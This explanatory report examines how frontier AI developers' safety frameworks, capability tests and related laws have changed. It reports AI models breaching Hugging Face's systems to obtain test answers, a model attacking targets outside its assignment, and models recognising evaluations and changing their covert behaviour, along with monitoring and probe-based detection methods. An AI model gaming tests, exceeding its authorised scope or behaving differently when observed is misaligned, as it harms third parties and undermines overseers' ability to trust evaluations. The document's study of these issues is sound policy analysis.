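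The table sorts 16 clauses by form.

| Form | Clause | What happened to it | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed input or interval | Anthropic: retest after each fourfold rise in effective compute (2023) | Kept in 2024; replaced in 2026 by an analysis of any "significantly more capable" model | It could not specify tests in detail in advance |
| | Anthropic: retest every three months (2023) | Extended to six months in 2024; replaced in 2026 by a risk report every three to six months | Three months forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones |
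| | Anthropic: a sixfold safety buffer, and 1 percent of compute spent on drawing out a model's abilities (2023) | Replaced in 2024 by general requirements | Fixed methods go out of date, and nobody could predict the right buffer |
| | OpenAI: test at every doubling of effective compute (2023) | Dropped in 2025 | None in the change log |
| | Google DeepMind: test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Replaced in 2025 by "regular" tests | Its announcement highlighted other changes |
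| Capability threshold | Anthropic: significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons (2024) | Kept, with small changes | |
| | Anthropic: ability to survive and copy itself without help (2023) | Since 2024 it prompts more tests but does not trigger safeguards | The abilities first described did not call for ASL-3 |
| | Anthropic: automation of AI research (2024) | Split in two in 2025; reworded repeatedly in 2026 | Hard to define in a measurable way |
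| | OpenAI: persuasion (2023) | Moved to other policies in 2025 | It did not fit the definition of severe harm |
| Prescribed safeguard | Anthropic: lists of controls for each safety level (2023) | Replaced by broader standards in 2024 and, for future models, by a required argument in 2026 | Lists were "overly rigid" |
| | Anthropic: ASL-3 security against most insiders (2024) | Narrowed in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated ones | The threats did not warrant it |
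| | OpenAI: an acceptable score when tests are repeated with safeguards switched on (2023) | Replaced in 2025 by a report on each safeguard | The old approach was "flawed" |
| | OpenAI: no further development of a model at the Critical level without adequate safeguards (2023) | Kept | |
| Required procedure | Anthropic: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards (2023) | Replaced in 2026 by pledges that depend on rivals | A pause by one company might leave the world less safe |
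| | OpenAI: independent audits of test results (2023) | Replaced in 2025 by outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted | None in the change log |
| | Anthropic: a named officer responsible for the policy (2023) | Kept, with wider duties | |

These clauses are a selection, so the proportions mean little. Even so, none of the five prescribed inputs and intervals remains in its original form, while Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons has hardly changed. That threshold describes a person's training and the harm they could do, and does not depend on how a model is built.

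Some thresholds also specify a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold, even after their combined effect had become dangerous.

The threshold for automated AI research has been much harder to define. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary year in which computing and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 81. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. AI could then do much of the research without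 meeting this part of the definition, although another part covers models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost.

### Retesting at multiples of effective compute

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better methods, and in Anthropic's example it rises ninefold in a year. At that pace, OpenAI's original rule would have required a test about every 3.8 months, Anthropic's every 7.6 months and Google DeepMind's every 9.8 months. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's promise to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

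These rules were based on the assumption that a model's abilities would grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic combined its fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer. If a model became dangerous at 24 units of effective compute, the tests would have to give a warning at a sixth of that, or 4 units. A model just below 4 units would pass, but Anthropic would test the next one before its effective compute exceeded 16 units, well short of 24.

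Reinforcement learning made the compute multiples a poor guide to when a test was due. If each round adds 10 percent to the operations used in training, a developer could run seven rounds without doubling the total, and each round might make the model much better at programming. Effective compute is meant to include such gains. But a developer can find out how much a new training method improves a model only by testing the model, and the rule was supposed to determine when to test.

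OpenAI had partly foreseen this, since its 2023 framework also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It therefore introduced automated tests that could keep up with these improvements, supported by slower studies with human experts. It also dropped the doubling rule, probably for the same reason, though none of the 12 items in the change log mentions the removal.

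The clause that replaced OpenAI's doubling rule covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not address. It includes distilled models with unexpected gains in ability, which the state laws leave out. This wording should outlast the doubling rule, but it is harder to check. An auditor could have compared a doubling with the training records, whereas OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the new clause covers an ambiguous case.

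Anthropic's three-month interval was meant to catch improvements that its compute multiple would miss, but it failed because of problems in carrying out the tests. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because existing methods could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. It had committed to the buffer before anyone knew how to measure it, so the problem was not that new technology had made the buffer outdated.

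The current policy keeps a calendar interval, requiring a public *risk report* every three to six months. Fixed deadlines are useful because they do not depend on how anyone trains a model. They also make it easy to see when a company is late, but they do not show whether the report is good.

### Gates placed before public release

The early frameworks focused on a model's public release. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two capability thresholds, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical. If a model reaches High for helping make biological weapons, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it externally, and must also secure the model during development.

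Internal use received less attention. Only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly required safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself, and only for "large-scale internal deployment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the new concern with internal use a large improvement, but tentatively favored having the ability to automate AI research trigger the same safeguards.

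A training run or a test is not obviously a "deployment", even if the model can run code and use tools. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of a model with tools.

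OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the monitored inference compute (the computation models use to produce output). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high if much of OpenAI's computing is not monitored inference.

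Since 2024, Anthropic has required access controls and monitoring for internal use, whereas a public release would require intensive attempts to defeat the safeguards. Its current policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. This requirement does not stop the company from using the model before it publishes the analysis. Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when it extended the safety reviews it held before external launches to some large-scale internal deployments.

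By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had arranged the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The 2025 framework already had a clause that suited new kinds of deployment. It requires OpenAI to reconsider a model if a significant change in how people can use it means the existing safety reports no longer apply. Releasing the weights is one example, and the clause would also cover turning a chat model into an agent.

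OpenAI's framework lists human review of a model's written reasoning as one possible safeguard. A change in architecture could disable it, because reviewers would have little to read if a model reasoned in internal numbers instead of words.

### When a model reached the Critical threshold

Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

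The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no models at this level and expected to update the framework before it had one, but sixteen months later it had not updated the framework.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told reporters it would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow development until it had the right safeguards. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned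 run. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls.

OpenAI also announced the rewrite that day. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been only hypothetical when the framework was written. It also says that most of the document dated from 2023, although OpenAI had reorganised its thresholds and safeguards in 2025. "No longer fits" is The Next Web's paraphrase; OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wanted stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, and safeguards that covered both training and deployment.

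OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company formally rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule. If the new requirements for isolating and monitoring models count as the missing standard, work that met them could continue. But OpenAI had promised a halt, and it described mostly a slowdown with some pauses. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the framework never specified what a Critical standard had to contain.

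The threshold itself named no architecture or training method, and OpenAI could still apply it to a model built much later. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Someone still had to judge whether this amounted to "many" critical systems.

The test for release was vaguer, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without setting a numerical threshold. The 2025 critique had objected that the phrase sounds like an adequate response to any level of danger, so it commits the company to very little. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards must catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

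OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Extra checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its new training practices into rules (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Its news page, *Safety*, shows no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. Who oversees the framework was also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

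### Outdated and inconvenient commitments

Developers have a motive to call a rule outdated when it becomes expensive to follow. A commitment is *outdated* if it no longer works because the technology has changed, but only *inconvenient* if it would still work and the company no longer wants to pay for it. To tell the two apart, one can ask whether a company that did not care about the expense would have made the same change, and whether the new commitment protects people as well as the old one did.

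The compute multiples pass this test fairly well, because even a cautious developer would have wanted a better trigger once reinforcement learning could improve a model with so little compute. OpenAI's former practice of repeating its capability tests with the safeguards switched on also passes fairly well. Such tests can show that a model usually refuses a plain request, but not that it will resist someone determined to get around the refusal.

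OpenAI dropped its commitment to independent audits, and new technology does not explain why. The 2023 framework promised that qualified outsiders would check its test results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the methods. Under the 2025 version, outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. More frequent releases make audits more expensive but don't make them useless. According to the 2025 critique, OpenAI had ignored the original promise, and the new wording is "weaker but more honest".

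Anthropic's change to its rules on insiders is also suspicious because of its timing. Until 14 May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control from the threats it covered. Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to get past a model's filters than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal them. This argument may well be right, but it did not depend on any new technology, so Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard.

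### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The 2025 version repeated this commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic removed this commitment and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

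Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is about competition, and would apply even if models were still built as they were in 2023.

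Advances in AI may have affected the timing of the rewrite. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since the dilemma was becoming more pressing. It also fits the less flattering one, that the company withdrew a promise shortly before it might have had to keep it.

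GovAI thought that being honest about constraints was, on balance, better than keeping commitments a company would not follow, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Another objection is that the original commitment gave rivals some assurance that Anthropic would stop if necessary, which might have made it easier for them to promise the same. How much this matters depends on whether any of them would have done so, and there is little evidence either way.

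Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so both promises depend on a threshold that Anthropic has found hard to define. Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

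In April 2025, OpenAI had added its own clause about rivals, under which it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The 2025 critique endorsed the clause because it could make OpenAI readier to admit to inadequate safeguards, but questioned whether the company would keep them more protective than the rival's.

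This clause is narrower than Anthropic's change, because OpenAI's safeguards remain compulsory unless it can show that an exception applies. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained the release of Astra. "More protective than the rival" could become a low standard. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could satisfy that condition by stopping slightly more than half. Any stricter limit would then have to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the company meets that condition.

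Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards it described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their protections depend on what competitors do. A safeguard can then lapse even though the danger it was written for has not changed, although this may be a reasonable response to competition.

Cost does not explain every change either. Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a major training run and accepted substantial monitoring costs, and its new rules for internal research were stricter than the old ones. But OpenAI acted after a breach and decided for itself when to resume. Under a voluntary framework, a company can tighten its rules after a scare and relax them later.

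California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so it can drop a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing the framework that California can enforce.

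## Whether AI capability tests keep measuring the danger

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests a model against it, and the test can stop working while the threshold remains sound. OpenAI's rule on biological weapons shows the steps between a fear and a decision:

1. The feared *harm* is that someone without training uses a known pathogen to kill many people.
2. The *threshold*, which OpenAI calls High, is meaningful help to such a novice.
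3. The *test* is indirect. OpenAI assumes that what novices mainly lack is practical laboratory skill, so it asks the model about experiments that have gone wrong. One set has 322 questions on virology.
4. OpenAI compares the *score* with a warning level. For the virology questions this is 31 percent, which only about one expert in five exceeded.
5. The company makes a *decision* about safeguards.

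According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 56 percent on the virology questions. Another set has 60 questions about tacit knowledge and a warning level of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent on that set if refusals count as failures and 90 percent if they count as correct answers, so whether it reached the warning level depends on how one counts about 16 refusals. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer.

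The last step, from test results to a conclusion about danger, often has the least support. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines OpenAI's report on o3, an earlier model that matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain how it had reached that conclusion or which results would have changed it.

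### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, does not test for danger, but it shows how fast this can happen. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 percent (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in early 2026. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI had revised the set in June, leaving 2 public problems and 41 private ones, so Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of the private problems.

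Leaked answers probably do not explain the rise in scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the problems OpenAI had not seen. The difference could be due to chance, but leaked answers would have made the model do better on the problems OpenAI had seen.

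A test for dangerous capabilities can lose its value long before scores approach 100 percent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, explains that companies used to rely on biology tests to help rule out danger, because models did worse than experts. By early 2025, the model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score can't rule out danger, but it also doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a virus.

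By September 2026 Astra was above the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High biology threshold. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Earlier models had also passed the tacit-knowledge test once refusals counted as correct, so a pass no longer shows that a model is more dangerous than earlier ones.

Cybersecurity tests have had the same problem. OpenAI retired two that it had used for the High threshold because models were scoring at or near the maximum. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. It may have achieved some of that score from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used it instead.

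OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra's score fell to 39 percent. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the original combines the best results from five attempts and gives partial credit. But Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test. The perfect score probably exaggerated what Astra could do with an unfamiliar flaw, but OpenAI was right to conclude that the model was dangerous.

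### The same model with a different set-up

A score also depends on what the tester gives the model to work with. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They gave six models far more tokens than usual, let them submit answers repeatedly, and had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. Each model tried each task ten times, and in half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

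| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

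The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The cybersecurity results are more worrying because all ten models tested on a separate set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Nobody knows how well they could have done with a higher limit.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. A test with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than it did the last.

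Feedback also increased the gains from repeated attempts, which added about 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was right and about 9 when it was not. A hacker usually gets this feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails, but someone trying to grow a virus may have to wait days for it.

Better software around the model can have an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard software, Astra scored 62.7 percent on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, at a cost of $26,000. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9 percent for $19,000.

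Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and anyone who can download them can do it after the developer has finished testing. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-14B, for security tasks. Its success rate on first attempts at one set of hacking challenges rose from 2.0 to 7.7 percent. Developers have rarely reported testing for such gains. Most entries in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' published tests, record no mention of fine-tuning for the task.

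A model can become considerably more capable than it was when tested if its developer later deploys it in new software that gives it tools and a larger token budget.

Safeguards can also vary with the product. When outside testers tried Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while the programming interface returned a refusal (*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*). A tester who overlooked this could have measured a mixture of two models, or mistaken a refusal for inability.

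### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers look for such recognition mainly by asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested, searching its written reasoning for remarks about testing, or examining its internal activity.

These measures can disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK institute on two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned, unprompted, that it was being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. The spontaneous remarks alone would have suggested that recognition was becoming rarer.

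*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random prompt from ordinary use over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what they do.

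Models often recognize tests designed to catch misconduct. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. OpenAI also had Astra continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. Models therefore seem much less likely to recognize tests built from real tasks, though they still recognize some.

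The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments summarised in *A Model Organism*. Researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, which changed how often it took covert actions. The size of the effect in ordinary testing is less clear. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that recognising tests had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

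A model that recognizes a test may behave carefully because it expects to be graded, or recklessly because it believes nothing in the test is real. Testers therefore cannot assume that recognition always makes a model look safer. In simulated security exercises, the UK institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how far this influenced its actions.

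OpenAI tried to correct for test recognition by looking only at coding tasks in which neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs in its reasoning of recognising the test. On those tasks, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious violations than Sol. This is useful evidence, but the correction misses any recognition that the models did not put into words. Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and testing lasted only three days.

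A model that recognizes a capability test could fail it deliberately, but it cannot fake a working attack. Recognition therefore casts doubt mainly on low scores, as small token budgets do, and those are the scores a developer needs to declare a model safe.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial can test more directly whether a model helps someone do a dangerous task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the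 samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

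The trial does not show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the control group and about 40 percent of the AI group to finish. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

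Even so, the result is a useful check on tests done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, but the contrast suggests that much of the advantage on computer-based problems does not carry over to the laboratory. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

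METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got access to two of them partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't wait for a trial like this.

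METR proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. The plan depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model's weights. The control group's result should stay useful longer than the AI group's, because it shows what novices can do without any model.

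Someone must still judge what a trial implies about real attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### Records of real incidents

Incidents can reveal dangers that no test was designed to find. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, they were trying to obtain the answers to a test of their hacking ability, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The test was meant to measure skill, but the incident showed that the models would attack a real company to improve their score. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures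 of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI based a new test on the breach, planting vulnerable services as bait around some extremely difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted substantial attacks on the bait in 55 percent of runs, while Astra mounted none. OpenAI acknowledges that this is limited evidence about other situations. There have also been too few incidents to estimate their rate reliably.

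### New tests, outside testers and margins

Developers can replace a saturated test, but the replacement may soon become saturated too. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI added for Astra, uses 19 privately written programs so that models cannot have memorised the answers. Astra solved 99.2 percent of the benchmark's challenges within four attempts, so the test was almost saturated the first time OpenAI reported results from it.

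New tests also need new warning levels. For its Critical biology threshold, OpenAI replaced two tests with three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. It set the warning levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. Using unpublished data prevents models from memorising the answers, but nobody yet knows which score on these tests corresponds to a real danger.

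Outside testers can catch a company's mistakes or wishful thinking, but they may have less time and weaker set-ups. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke into a browser build that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Different targets may partly explain the different results, but OpenAI might not have rated Astra Critical based on Irregular's results alone.

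A safety margin can compensate for tests that understate what a model can do. Suppose that a score of 50 percent indicates danger and a model scores 42 percent with a small token budget. If a larger budget typically adds 12 points, the developer should treat the model as dangerous. But a margin based on old models may be too small for new ones that gain more from extra tokens. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its sixfold buffer.

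### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers can also apply safeguards before they have proof of danger. In July 2025 OpenAI took what it called "a precautionary approach" and treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The laboratory trial, then under way, later found no significant benefit from models of that generation, but its range of estimates was too wide to show that the precaution was unnecessary.

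The company did the same with Astra's hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its controls based on a few days of preliminary results, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Waiting for confirmation would have left a dangerous model under weaker controls until then.

This rule works well with saturated tests, because a test that can no longer rule out danger is a reason to act. Its drawback is that the safeguards may block legitimate users' work. It also needs some way to lift the restrictions if they prove unnecessary. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials might change its High rating for Astra in biology, but as long as trials are slow and rare, most models will probably keep such a rating by default.

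OpenAI did not apply the same caution to the Critical threshold in biology. Astra scored below the preliminary warning levels on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. Yet the same system card describes its capability results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Treating Astra as Critical as a precaution would have been much more disruptive here, because that rating triggers OpenAI's rule on halting development.

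## AI rules that fix a goal and leave the method open

Capability tests can go out of date within months, and legislatures often take years to amend a law. Recent AI laws therefore put broad duties in the statute and leave the methods to documents that are easier to replace. Independent experts drafted Europe's main document of this kind, while in California each developer writes its own.

### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

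Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. Phrases such as "state of the art" and "adequate" don't specify a particular method, so the duties can become stricter without an amendment as practice improves. These phrases also make it hard for a regulator to prove that a company has broken the law.

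The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies more detail. The ten commitments in its safety and security chapter require signatories, among other things, to write a safety framework, define measurable levels of risk, and send the European Commission's AI Office a *model report* explaining why each model's remaining risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

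Signatories can also use alternative methods, and the Code is clearest about this for security. It sets the goal of protecting a model's weights from thieves and insiders, then lists measures such as strong encryption of stored weights. A company can replace these measures only with others that achieve the same objectives. For safety more generally, the preamble recognises that developers may find more efficient ways to achieve equal or better results, but it does not explain how to establish that two methods achieve equal results. Engineers can compare two kinds of encryption, but there is no agreed way to compare two tests of whether a model will deceive its users.

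According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must reconsider the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. The six-month limit is useful because a company may not notice that a series of small changes has made its report wrong.

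Formal European standards are expected to take over much of the Code's role under the Act, and a developer that follows one will be presumed to comply. European standards bodies missed their 2025 target for a separate set of standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on those systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Broad duties may remain valid for decades, but companies can struggle to comply with them until someone specifies the details.

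### California's duty to publish and follow a framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

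This approach is known as "trust but verify", a phrase *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used for its principles. The state trusts developers to choose their methods because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that others can check.

A developer could comply with SB 53 on paper by promising very little, and the law gives it a reason to keep its framework vague. If it promises to run a named test before every release, the attorney general can show that it skipped one, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promises only "appropriate" testing. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be 0.01 percent of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent, or $300 million, under the EU Act. Publicity may matter more than the fine, but outsiders also need specific promises to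 notice a breach.

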